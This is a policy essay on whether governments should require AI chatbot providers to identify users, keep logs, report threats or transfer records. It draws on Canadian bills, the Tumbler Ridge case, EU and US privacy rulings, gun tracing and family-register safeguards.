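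Conversations are also easy to misread. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (JCCF, 2026), a Canadian civil liberties group, describes AI as a tool for testing ideas, drafting arguments and exploring doubts. A student might ask a chatbot for the best case for a view she despises. Even an accurate log could mislead an official about what she believes. If she expected officials to read it, she might not ask. The German constitutional court worried about this kind of self-censorship in 1983.

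### Four different duties

Suppose a man pays for a chatbot and asks it about depression, his trade union and a chemistry problem. A law could treat him in four ways, which people often confuse:

- Customer identification: the company checks his passport or phone number when he opens the account. The state gets nothing unless it asks.
- Reports to the police: the company tells the police about him only if it thinks he may hurt somebody.
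- Log retention: the company keeps records of his activity for a fixed period, in case the police want them later.
- Bulk transfer: the company sends his records to a government database along with everybody else's, although nobody suspects him of anything.

Only bulk transfer would give the state a full registry of users, and neither of the Canadian bills now before parliament would require it. But identification and log retention together come fairly close, because they let the police look up named users and their account histories one person at a time.

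China already requires AI providers to identify their users and report illegal use to the authorities. Its 2023 rules on synthetic media make providers verify users' real identities, for example through a phone or identity card number. Its generative AI rules, from the same year, require providers that find a user breaking the law to keep the records and report the matter. They also forbid providers to keep identifiable inputs unlawfully, which gives users some privacy from companies. But Chinese law punishes a good deal of political speech, so a duty to report illegal use that would catch a bomb-maker in Canada can also catch a dissident in China. Copying the wording elsewhere carries a similar risk, because a later government can change what is illegal.

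### The account that OpenAI banned

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT conversations several times the previous June, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a McGill University brief to Canadian ministers (Owen and Hayes, 2026). Employees debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided the case didn't meet their threshold for doing so and banned the account instead.

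OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the company's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). O'Leary wrote that human reviewers had read the conversations and found no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria for reporting, because someone planning violence may never mention the target, the means and the timing to a chatbot, and it would have reported the account under the new criteria. O'Leary also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public.

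This is the best argument for a reporting duty. OpenAI had the warning, and people inside the company thought the police should know. JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) calls it uncertain whether existing law required OpenAI to report. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April. In June Marc Miller, the minister behind Canada's new online safety bill, called the failure "an egregious human error", as Cheng reported.

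It is harder to say whether a report would have prevented the killings, since the police would have had to act effectively on it eight months in advance. Outsiders also can't judge how alarming the conversations were. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the case, and the company is challenging the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province has also sued OpenAI in California.

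Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, wanted to know which conversations the police are "currently blind to", according to paNOW, a local news site. The police don't hear most private conversations, and they usually need a judge's permission to listen to one. Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, supports a narrowly drafted law. But in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), she said that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable".

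### What the Canadian bill would require

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), on 10 June 2026. The bill would require a new Digital Safety Commission to issue guidelines on when large services should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and what information the police should get. The guidelines would have to cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that somebody will kill or seriously injure another person.

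The bill therefore calls for guidelines on reporting but creates no duty to report. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained about this the next day, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports that in September she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable.

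Companies would definitely have to disclose their own conduct. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, every regulated operator must describe how it decides to involve the police and how often it does so. Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34* quotes the version of this requirement for online services other than social media and chatbots. These services must disclose the number of notifications, the agencies notified and the circumstances, but no personal information, so the public would not learn who had been reported.

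Civil libertarians expect the guidelines to work like a duty to report. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an Epoch Times article on the JCCF's website, predicts that vague guidelines and large penalties will push companies to report people just to be safe. The police would then receive private conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's authorisation to obtain. Before the bill appeared, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argued in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (2026) that a reporting duty for chatbots would dismantle protections for private communications and against proactive monitoring.

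Two details of the bill support them. It exempts private messages on social media, but the exemption doesn't mention chatbots. The bill therefore covers a teenager who tells a chatbot something frightening, but not one who tells a friend the same thing in a private message. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* explains that the Act concentrates on services where content can spread publicly and quickly. Chatbot conversations, like private messages, don't spread publicly. The government could reply that a company has more responsibility for a chatbot than for messages it only delivers, because the chatbot is its own product and takes part in the conversation. That justifies rules about what the chatbot says, but it doesn't make the user's side of the conversation less private.

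The bill also says that operators need not search proactively for harmful content. But a chatbot would have to recognise when a user intends to hurt someone, interrupt the conversation and direct the user to human help. A company would need some kind of detector for that, and the detector would give it cases to consider reporting.

The House of Commons committee will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). One worthwhile amendment would bar the commission from penalising a company for a careful decision not to report.

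### How many reports would be wrong?

Dangerous people are rare, so even a very good detector mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose a billion people use chatbots and 1,000 of them are planning serious violence. A detector catches 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

correct reports = 0.9 × 1,000 = 900

false reports = 0.001 × 999,999,000 ≈ 1,000,000

Only about one report in 1,100 concerns a dangerous person. The detector also misses 100 dangerous people. For half the reports to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 1.1 million harmless users.

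The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them:

| Dangerous users in a billion | Harmless users wrongly flagged | Correct reports | False reports | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 90,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 900 | 10,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 90,000 | 10,000 | 9 in 10 |

Reporting therefore works much better for common offences than for rare ones. The number of people wrongly flagged also depends on whether the detector examines users or individual conversations. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of conversations, and the errors are independent, someone who has 100 conversations a year has a 9.5% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. Among a billion such users, that would be about 95 million people.

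Companies can have people check the flags before reporting anyone, as OpenAI did. At ten minutes each, a million flags would take around 167,000 hours, or roughly 90 full-time employees for a year, which a large company can afford. If the reviewers correctly dismissed 99% of the false flags and kept 90% of the true ones, the police would receive 810 correct reports and 10,000 false ones, or about one correct report in 13. This is much better than reporting every flag, but reviewers still report some harmless people and miss some dangerous ones. They missed a dangerous person in the Tumbler Ridge case, and the natural response to such a mistake is to report more people.

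Going by published figures, older reporting systems are far from perfectly accurate but do better than one in 1,100. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 206,000 reports of suspected child abuse material in 2024 from the American centre that collects them from internet companies, and found that about 48% concerned nothing criminal under German law. This result is relatively good partly because software can compare an uploaded picture with known abuse images, whereas nobody has a comparable library of what people type before a murder.

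Bank reports are a closer comparison, since a bank also has to guess what a customer intends. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions and found that investigators had followed up a median of about 4% of reports. That figure probably understates the reports' value, because the institute wants banks to file fewer of them and an investigator may find an old one useful years later. But banks risk large fines if they miss something, and US law protects them from lawsuits over what they report. This gives them a strong incentive to file when in doubt, and AI companies would have the same incentive.

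A false report harms a person more than a false bank alert if armed officers come to the door or the file reappears when that person applies for a job. Novelists, crime historians and people with intrusive thoughts would be overrepresented among the harmless users flagged. It makes sense to limit compulsory reports to credible threats against life that a human reviewer has confirmed. A law this narrow might not have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account, given how the company's reviewers judged it at the time. That is a serious drawback, but a wider duty would produce many false reports for each additional correct one.

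### Does it help to know who the customer is?

The shooter's second account is a good argument for customer identification. Banning an account achieves little if its owner can open another within minutes under a new email address. A company that had checked her identity could have connected the two accounts.

Cyberattacks provide another argument. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial models.

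Identification would help with only part of this. If someone resells access, the developer sees one customer making an implausible number of requests and could use a verified name to pursue them, unless the identity was stolen. But someone who runs an open model on their own hardware has no account with the developer. The agency also thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, which suggests that governments would gain more by getting organisations to install updates.

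Developers already report some hackers voluntarily. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to target about 30 organisations. The company banned the accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Such reports are easier to defend than reports about violent thoughts, because the evidence includes attacks on real computers. A developer can also warn victims without naming the user. But security researchers legitimately do much of the same work as attackers, so a developer that can't tell which a user is should ask the user before reporting them.

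Making everyone prove who they are would remove anonymity from people who need it, such as someone asking how to leave a violent husband who pays the phone bill. It would also create a collection of identity documents that thieves could steal. Canadians are having a similar argument about Bill C-34's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. MediaPolicy.ca expects platforms to approve most adults based on their past activity and to require photo identification or a face scan from anyone who seems close to 16. *Fix Bill C-34*, a campaign by the Canadian digital rights group OpenMedia, objects to "turning every user's identity into a compliance checkpoint".

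A law could require identification only from customers who want something unusually risky, such as a model without the normal safeguards against helping with hacking, or as much access as a large business would use. These customers are mostly companies and professionals. Someone who wants help with a letter to their landlord could remain anonymous.

### Keeping logs in case the police want them

Canada's other bill, C-22, would let the government require electronic service providers to keep *metadata*, which is data about a communication other than its content, such as its time and the device's location. Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt (2026) note in *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part 2* that the maximum retention period has fallen from a year to six months. The police would still need a warrant. According to Geist's *The Lawful Access Privacy Risks*, the bill as introduced also excluded the content of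 communications, web browsing history and social media activity from the retention requirement.

The retention power could apply to chatbots. Geist (2026), in *Surveillance By Design*, reports that officials told senators the bill could cover AI services, and that they acknowledged its wording was broader than in any comparable country they had examined. If the exclusion for content applied to chatbots, a log would omit what someone had asked but might still show that they had used a mental health chatbot at three in the morning, away from home.

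The government also wants companies to record things they don't record now. Senator Colin Deacon proposed limiting retention to metadata that providers already collect, but his proposal lost 38 to 32 (Geist, 2026, *The Bill C-22 Metadata Debate*). The bill's sponsor, Baltej Dhillon, compared the data to what police used to find in the telephone book. But the telephone book didn't show who communicated with whom, when, or where they were, which is how he had earlier described the data.

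The Senate passed the bill on 3 December by 58 votes to 6 (Geist 2026, *I Obviously Believe It Can*). Senators had added a requirement that the cabinet be satisfied that every obligation it imposes by regulation is necessary and proportionate. The next day the government gave notice that it would oppose this change (Geist 2026, *Removing the Guardrails*). Geist thinks that dropping the requirement would make the law more vulnerable in court. The requirement is very close to the German test of necessity. If the government is confident that each retention order is necessary, it would lose little by having to confirm this.

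The EU's Court of Justice has been stricter. In *Digital Rights Ireland* in 2014, it struck down a directive that required telecommunications companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for six months to two years. In *Tele2 Sverige* in 2016, it ruled that member states could not require general and indiscriminate retention of such data, even to fight serious crime. Most of the retained data would have been about people with no link to any crime, and together it could reveal their habits, movements and relationships.

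The court later allowed some exceptions. Under *La Quadrature du Net* in 2020, a state facing a genuine and serious threat to its national security can order general retention for a limited time, subject to review. It can also order retention that targets particular people or places, and general retention of internet addresses for a limited period. These cases concerned communications providers, and a chatbot company could be in a different legal category. But the judges relied on the rights to private life and data protection, and chatbot conversations would reveal much more than a list of phone calls, so a law requiring companies to store every conversation would probably fail as well.

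The police have a less intrusive option when they already suspect someone. In the United States, they can tell a provider to preserve the records it holds on that person for 90 days, renewable once, while they apply for a court order. This doesn't help if the company deleted the records before anyone was suspicious. Retaining everyone's records solves that problem, but it treats every user as a possible suspect.

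People other than the police also seek stored logs. In May 2025 an American court hearing the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. These included chats that users had chosen to delete, even though the newspaper was investigating copying rather than users. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' choices, and the obligation to keep new chats ended that September.

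### American rulings on customer records

American customers have little constitutional protection for records that a company holds about them. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks identify customers, keep copies of cheques and report large cash transactions. The Supreme Court upheld these requirements 6–3 in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). It held that making a bank keep records was not a search, and that the government could reasonably require reports of cash transactions above $10,000. Justice Powell joined the majority but warned that reports reaching much further into people's affairs could violate their privacy. A bank statement can show which doctors and causes a person pays, and a chatbot log often also shows the person's reasons.

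Two years later the court decided *United States v. Miller*, in which federal agents had subpoenaed the bank records of a man suspected of making untaxed whiskey. The court held that he could not object, because the records belonged to the banks and he had taken the risk that they would pass the information on. Applied strictly, this reasoning would leave chatbot users with no constitutional objection either.

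The Supreme Court has since limited the third-party doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The court ruled five to four that police generally need a warrant for such records, because they give a detailed picture of someone's life and people can hardly avoid creating them. Chatbot conversations seem at least as revealing, so users have a good argument for the same protection. The government could answer that nobody has to confide in a chatbot, though this becomes less convincing as employers and public offices adopt chatbots.

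Companies that hold records about their customers have sometimes challenged government access in court more successfully than the customers themselves. Los Angeles required hotels to record guests' names, addresses and vehicles, keep the records for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. A hotel owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule 5–4 because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment. The owners had not challenged the duty to keep the records, and it remained in force.

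*Airbnb v. City of New York* is closer to bulk transfer. A 2018 law would have required home rental platforms to give the city their hosts' names, addresses and rental details every month so that it could find illegal short-term rentals. The demand covered hosts whether or not the city had any reason to suspect them. In January 2019 a federal judge blocked the law before it took effect, finding that it probably violated the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The parties then settled, so no higher court reviewed the judge's reasoning, but an AI company ordered to hand over all its user records would cite the decision.

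Removing names weakens the legal protection. Los Angeles required scooter companies to report the location and route of every trip, without the rider's name. In *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* (2022), a federal appeals court rejected a rider's challenge because riders knowingly give their location to the company, and because separate scooter trips reveal far less than months of phone tracking.

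Applying that reasoning to chatbots would be risky, because people identify themselves in what they type. In 2006 AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users with numbers in place of names. Reporters traced one number to a woman in Georgia from her searches for local services and people with her surname. Conversations contain more clues than searches, so a law should treat chatbot logs as personal data even after a company has removed the names.

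### What totals can show

A regulator can learn a lot about misuse without knowing who is responsible. Companies could report how many accounts they banned for attempted hacking, how many users they reported to the police and how many police requests they received. OpenAI's figure on suicidal conversations is a total of this kind. Health officials can use it to see how large the problem is, and it doesn't identify any of the 1.2 million people.

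Totals are hard to interpret without knowing what each company counts as misuse and how it looks for it. If a company bans twice as many accounts as last year, hackers may have become more active or the company may have improved its detector. A company that doesn't look for misuse can report none. Regulators should therefore prescribe the categories and ask how the detector works and how often it is wrong. The police could supply the most useful missing number, which is how many of the reports they received turned out to matter.

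Small totals can identify people. If a company reports that it referred one user in a town of 2,000 people to the police, the neighbours may be able to guess who it was. To reduce this risk, officials can combine the counts for small towns, withhold counts below a minimum or add a small random number to each count. A change of ten hardly affects a total of 50,000, but it hides whether a small town's true count was zero or three.

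*Sampling* lets a company estimate things it hadn't thought to count. If reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and 1% concern hacking, the true share is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. But sampling is almost useless for finding a small number of dangerous users. A random sample of 100,000 users from the billion in the earlier example would have only about a 10% chance of including any of the 1,000 dangerous ones. Sampling also requires a stranger to read some people's private conversations, so the reviewers should work at the company and take no copies away.

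Software can do most of this reading. Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, uses a model to summarise each conversation in a sample, leaving out identifying details. It then groups similar summaries, uses a model to describe each group, and discards groups with too few users. Analysts see only the remaining descriptions. They might learn that many people had started asking for help with a particular kind of fraud, and how quickly the number was growing.

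Clio may let some private details through, because the model that removes them can make mistakes. It will also tend to miss a lone attacker doing something unusual, because the rule that hides small groups to protect their privacy also hides dangerous ones. A regulator who sees only the final summary has to trust the company that produced it. An independent auditor could test the system by adding invented conversations to the sample and checking which ones appear in the results.

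### The five tests

Bulk transfer does badly on all five tests drawn from the German census judgment. Nobody can state in advance a precise purpose for collecting a billion people's conversations. Most of the data is unnecessary for finding criminals, and almost every conversation becomes more revealing when combined with tax, health or immigration records. Police, intelligence agencies and welfare offices would find respectable reasons to want access. Deletion wouldn't undo what officials had already learned, and a thief who stole the data once could blackmail people for decades.

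General log retention has a clearer purpose, preserving evidence, but it is hard to justify as necessary because nearly everyone whose data it covers will never be a suspect. Requiring a warrant helps limit access to the logs, but it would still be better to let the police preserve one person's records at a time, with a judge's approval soon afterwards.

Customer identification meets the test of necessity only for unusually dangerous services. The company should store identity documents separately from conversations and delete its copies once it has checked them. It could keep a hash of each document number, which is a code computed from the number, to recognise banned customers who return. Document numbers are easy to guess, so the company would have to use a secret key to compute the hash.

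Reports of credible threats to life have a specific purpose and can meet the test of necessity if a person has reviewed the case. The law should limit a report to the threatening passages and the information needed to find the user, since the police don't need the user's other conversations to prevent an attack. It should also forbid the police to pass the report to immigration or tax officials.

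Deletion matters most here because so many reports will be false. If companies sent 10,000 false reports a year, as in the example, and the police kept them all, within a decade they would hold 100,000 files on harmless people whom software and a human reviewer had wrongly flagged. Police should delete a report within a few months unless it leads to an investigation. When they delete one, they should tell the person it was about, unless that would endanger somebody. An independent body should check a random selection of reports each year, including cases in which officers kept the file.

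## Does the information have to sit in one central database?

A regulator needs a central list only of who develops large models and whom to call about each one. Developers can keep the detailed records and produce them when an official has a reason to ask. American police trace hundreds of thousands of guns a year in roughly this way, because federal law forbids a central gun registry. But scattered records can still end up in one place. The US government, for example, now holds more than a billion records from gun dealers that have closed.

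### One request, four arrangements

Suppose police find a copy of an unreleased AI model on a criminal's server late on a Friday. An official wants to know which organisations held copies, so that she can warn them and look for the leak. Ten developers have models of this kind, and each has a list of the organisations that hold copies of its models.

If the government keeps all ten lists centrally, she can look up the model and have the answer in seconds, even if the developer won't cooperate or has gone out of business. McKernon and colleagues, who propose a centralised government database, argue that it would help countries share information quickly after an unforeseen event. But any colleague with the same access can look up the model too, and a thief who breaks in, as intruders have at several American regulators, gets all ten lists.

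Estonia keeps records in separate databases and has connected them since 2001 through a system called X-Road. An agency that needs information from another sends a signed, encrypted request directly to that agency's server. The server checks whether the requesting agency may make that kind of request, returns the answer and logs the exchange. If AI developers ran such servers, an official could get an answer almost as fast as from a central database. A break-in at one server would expose only that developer's list, though someone who stole the official's login could still request every developer's list.

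A flaw in the connections between separate databases can expose as much data as a breach of a central one. In July 2021 a hacker in Tallinn downloaded about 286,000 Estonians' identity photos through a government service that was supposed to release them one at a time to people entitled to them.

Under a third arrangement, each company keeps its own list and shows it to officials on demand. An official has to reach someone at the company, who then has to confirm that she is really an official. McKernon and colleagues note that when businesses register, they already name an agent to accept legal papers. An AI law could require large developers to name someone who answers at any hour. Someone who broke into the regulator's systems would not get the lists, because the companies hold them. The main weakness is that the company may be responsible for the leak and could change its list before handing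 it over.

An independent body, such as an auditor, could hold copies of all ten lists and release one when the official gives a lawful reason. She couldn't browse the lists, and the company couldn't rewrite its list after the leak. But the body would be as attractive to thieves as a central store unless it encrypted the lists. It could split each key among itself, a court and the regulator so that any two of them could open a list, though this might require contacting a judge outside working hours.

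| Arrangement | Who can search | What a thief gets | Urgent answer (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central store | Any official with access | All ten lists | Seconds |
| Separate registers on a network | Any official with permission for that kind of question | One list, or all ten with a stolen login | Seconds to minutes |
| Company records, shown on demand | Company staff; officials only through a demand | One company's list, and none from the regulator | Hours to a day |
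| Independent body | Its staff, after a lawful request | All ten lists, unless it encrypts them | Hours |

### How American police trace a gun

The United States has decades of experience with records that stay with companies. Congress banned a federal gun registry in 1986 (Mone, 2023, *ATF handcuffed by archaic records system*). The ban stops the government from making rules to move gun dealers' records to a government facility or set up any system for registering guns or their owners.

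The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) therefore traces a gun through the companies that sold it. When police recover a pistol, they send its markings to the bureau's National Tracing Center. The centre asks the manufacturer which wholesaler bought the pistol, then asks the wholesaler which dealer bought it. The dealer searches its records for the serial number and finds the form that names the buyer. If that buyer later sold the pistol privately, the trace usually ends with them.

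Under ATF's *Responses to requests for information*, each business must answer at once, or within 24 hours at most, so a trace through a manufacturer, a wholesaler and a dealer could take up to three days. A dealer who doubts a caller's identity can ring the centre back on a published number. A similar check could have helped Japanese municipalities when detectives' accomplices sent them forged requests for family registers by post.

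Many large companies let the centre query their electronic sales records directly, which speeds up the process. According to ATF's *National Tracing Center Fact Sheet* (2025), the centre can search these records only by serial number, and the data stays with the company. This part of the system works much like X-Road.

The centre handled 614,995 traces in the 2024 financial year, or about 1,700 a day, according to ATF's proposed rule *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026). About three quarters of them, some 464,000, identified a buyer. The number of requests has grown by nearly 70% in ten years, according to ATF's *NTC Public Comments Summary and Responses*. A regulator questioning a dozen AI developers would send far fewer requests.

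Officials can trace a gun quickly in an urgent case without a central registry. After a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, in July 2022, police got his name from a trace of the rifle he had left behind and arrested him within hours. After a mass shooting in Los Angeles County in January 2023, police found no match for a recovered gun in California's own system, but an ATF trace identified the suspect. The second case also shows that a central system can lack the answer. ATF (2026) chose both cases to defend the tracing centre, so they are weak evidence of how long an ordinary trace takes.

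A trace starts with a gun and leads to a person. To list a person's guns, an official would have to ask every dealer in the country, and there were 128,960 active licence holders in 2024. Officials can therefore trace a gun used in a crime fairly easily, but it is very hard for them to compile the lists that gun owners fear. An AI law could similarly let officials ask about a model or an incident, but not search for a user by name.

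### The records of closed dealers

The exception is dealers that close without a successor, which must send their records to the tracing centre within 30 days. The centre scans these records, which include buyers' names and addresses and the make, model and serial number of their guns. ATF held 920,664,765 of them in November 2021, according to Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine. *ATF Contends 1.4 Billion Firearm Records Do Not Constitute a Gun Registry* (Edwards, 2026) reproduces figures from the campaign group Gun Owners of America showing 1,414,088,513 by September 2026, about 54% more.

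ATF says this is not a registry because its staff can't search the scans by name or with text-recognition software. Gun Owners of America replies that ATF has only switched off the name search and could easily restore it. Parsons (2026), writing for the gun-control group Everytown in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, accuses gun groups of fearmongering and points out that four provisions of federal law prevent a registry.

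ATF may be right about what its staff can do now, but its opponents have a good point about what a later government could do. Text-recognition software that read 1,000 pages a second would get through 1.3 billion pages in about 15 days. The law and the disabled search would stop a curious employee, but a government that had decided to build a registry would already have the records, which are the hard part. Thieves might also want them. In August 2026, ATF confirmed that hackers had broken into a separate system with data on targets of its investigations, though it found no sign that they had reached its other systems (The Record, *DOJ firearms agency says hackers breached system containing investigation targets*).

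In May 2026 ATF proposed to delete records from dealers that have closed after 20 or 30 years, and to let working dealers destroy theirs after the same period. Old records are less useful because most traced guns are fairly new. Police recovered half of the guns traced between 2017 and 2021 within about three and a half years of a shop selling them. Of the 1.3 billion images ATF held in June 2025, about 500 million (38%) were more than 20 years old. Records of that age, including those still with dealers, accounted for only 11% of successful traces in 2024.

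But 11% is still 49,920 traces in a year. Everytown's *Comment on Proposed Rule on "Firearm Records Retention Periods"* (2026) strongly opposes the rule, and Parsons warns that it could hinder roughly 50,000 traces a year. The counts in ATF's proposal imply that a 30-year limit would save about 20,500 of these traces, although the accompanying text puts the gain at almost 10,000.

Neither limit would satisfy people who fear a registry, because ATF would still keep about 800 million images of newer records, which are more likely to show where a gun is now. Michael Cloud, a Republican congressman, wants the administration to destroy the whole collection. The House held a hearing on the subject on 18 November, according to a committee statement carried by Targeted News Service.

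AI companies also fail and get taken over, so a law that leaves records with developers has to cover what happens to those records afterwards. If they automatically went to the regulator, officials would slowly assemble the central database the law was meant to avoid. It would be better to require the buyer or the insolvency administrator to keep the training records for a fixed period and delete the users' conversations immediately.

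### Filing a fingerprint instead of the record

A company that keeps its own records can rewrite them after something goes wrong. A *cryptographic commitment* prevents this without revealing the records. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a fingerprint of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, it is practically impossible to recover the file from its fingerprint or to construct another file with the same fingerprint.

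A developer would use one like this:

1. At the end of a training run, it writes a record of the dates, the hardware, the compute and the safety tests. It joins a long, secret random number to the record and calculates fingerprint = hash(random number + record).
2. It sends the regulator only the fingerprint, which the regulator stores with the date.
3. If an official later has a reason to see the record, the developer hands over the record and the random number. The official repeats the calculation and checks that the result matches the stored fingerprint.

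The random number prevents anyone from guessing the record from its fingerprint. Suppose the record contained only a compute figure between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations, rounded to two significant digits. There are about 270 such figures, so anyone with the fingerprint could try them all on a laptop in less than a second. Adding a secret 256-bit random number creates far too many possibilities to try.

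A match proves that the developer had this exact record when it filed the fingerprint and has not altered it since. If the model is involved in an accident a year later, the developer can't go back and add safety tests it never ran.

A match does not prove that the record is true or complete. If a developer wrote down less compute than it used, the fingerprint will still match the false record. A developer can also leave out a second training run and fingerprint only the rest. Officials would still have to compare the record with electricity and cloud bills, and talk to the people who did the work.

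A dishonest developer could file fingerprints of several versions of a run's record and later reveal the most flattering version, so the regulator should accept only one fingerprint per run. The developer could also delete an embarrassing record and claim to have lost it. Since nobody can rebuild a record from its fingerprint, the penalty for losing a record should be about as high as the penalty for falsifying one. If researchers find a weakness in the hash function, developers should file new fingerprints made with a stronger function.

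More frequent filing makes lying harder. A developer that files a fingerprint of its logs every day of a 69-day run has to invent any false entries as it goes along, before it knows what an investigator will ask, and keep them consistent with one another.

A developer can also reveal one line of a record and keep the rest secret. Suppose the record has 1,024 lines. The developer calculates a fingerprint for each line, using a different random number each time. It then joins the fingerprints in pairs and calculates a fingerprint for each pair, which leaves 512. After ten rounds one fingerprint remains, which the developer files. To reveal a line, the developer gives an official the line, its random number and ten of the other fingerprints. The official uses these to repeat the calculation and check that the result matches the fingerprint on file. An official can therefore check the date of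 one safety test without seeing the compute figure or the sources of the training data.

If companies keep their own records and file only commitments, which are digital fingerprints of those records, someone who stole the regulator's files would get only the fingerprints and filing dates. The thief might still work out how often each company trains a model. Commitments also don't speed up urgent answers, because the company still has to send the record.

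### Safeguards in family registers

German registrars can also disclose only part of an entry. A birth certificate normally names the parents, but the person it concerns can ask the registrar to leave them out, so an employer who needs a date of birth doesn't have to learn about the family. The registrar still sees everything, and the option protects only people who ask for it. Hardly anyone requested Japan's single-entry certificates, so the shorter certificate should probably be the default.

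Germany's 2006 reform bill, from the Deutscher Bundestag, also protects people in danger through *Sperrvermerke*, or blocking notes. A woman who has fled a violent husband can ask for one if disclosing her entry would put her life, health or freedom at risk. Relatives who could normally get a certificate then cannot, unless a court decides that they have an overriding need for it.

It is hard to measure how well blocking notes work, because nobody can count the attacks they prevent. One risk is that the woman has to apply before her husband does. Another is that relatives' entries are linked, so a note on her own entry might not be enough if her new name also appeared in her child's.

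Under the same bill, registrars take no instructions from superiors when they certify a person's status, so a mayor can't order one to issue a false certificate. They keep the registers in local offices, with a second electronic copy stored elsewhere. But the bill lets the German states set up central registers, which suggests that the government did not regard local storage as an important protection in itself.

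Japanese municipalities introduced a notification system after scriveners sold copies of family registers to detectives. Residents who sign up in advance get a letter after the office gives a copy of their record to an agent or a stranger. Every municipality in Wakayama has such a system, according to the prefecture. In the city of Otsu, the letter gives the date, the type of document and whether the applicant was an individual, a company or a professional such as a lawyer, but not the applicant's name. The city of Miyoshi lets residents request the name separately.

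The exceptions are large. Utsunomiya City sends no notice when a government body asks for the record, or when a lawyer or scrivener needs it for a dispute. The exception for disputes protects creditors, but a clerk might also have applied it to the invented property claims on the Prime ring's forged forms.

The city of Kitakyushu writes to people only after a confirmed misuse, and it covers all its residents without asking them to sign up. But it admits that it can't confirm an improper request once the retention period for the application form has expired.

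Some evidence suggests that advance registration works. Hiji Town (2024) reports that a misuse case in its prefecture led to an arrest because the victim had signed up for notices. One arrest doesn't show how many people the notices deter, and Kitakyushu says only that a deterrent effect can be expected.

Even low take-up could make life difficult for people who buy and sell records in bulk. If 1% of residents sign up and a fraudster requests 100 records at random, the chance that at least one resident gets a letter is:

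1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Someone who makes 1,000 requests will almost certainly set off at least one notice. A stalker who wants a single record has only a 1% chance of setting one off, unless his victim already fears him and has signed up for notices.

Notices also help when registers are separate and no clerk sees the whole pattern of requests. The Prime ring spread its requests so widely that even a city as large as Osaka received only a small share of them. One log covering all municipalities might have revealed much sooner that a single scrivener was asking for records all over the country. The log would need only the applicant's name and the date, so the registers could stay where they were.

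### What would a hostile government have to do?

Notices and access logs deter a clerk from selling a record or looking up a former partner, because the clerk's superiors will punish the misuse. They do little if the superiors want the record themselves. Miyoshi and Utsunomiya already send no notice when the request comes from a government body. A hostile government could even use blocking notes to see who is in hiding.

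Storing records separately gives only limited protection. The Dutch population cards were in municipal offices in 1940, and the occupiers could use them because local officials obeyed. A system like Estonia's X-Road would make this easier, because a government that controlled the permissions could send the same query to every database in an afternoon. Estonia plans for an invasion by keeping copies of important databases in Luxembourg, so that the state could keep working if the originals were destroyed. But the copies would not stop an invader from reading the originals.

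American gun dealers would be harder to use in this way. A government that wanted a full registry could order all of the nearly 129,000 licence holders to hand over their records, but it would have to do so openly. Some would refuse, others would sue, and gun owners would have time to react. Officials could send secret demands to ten AI companies in one morning, so splitting records among so few holders protects them much better from thieves than from the state.

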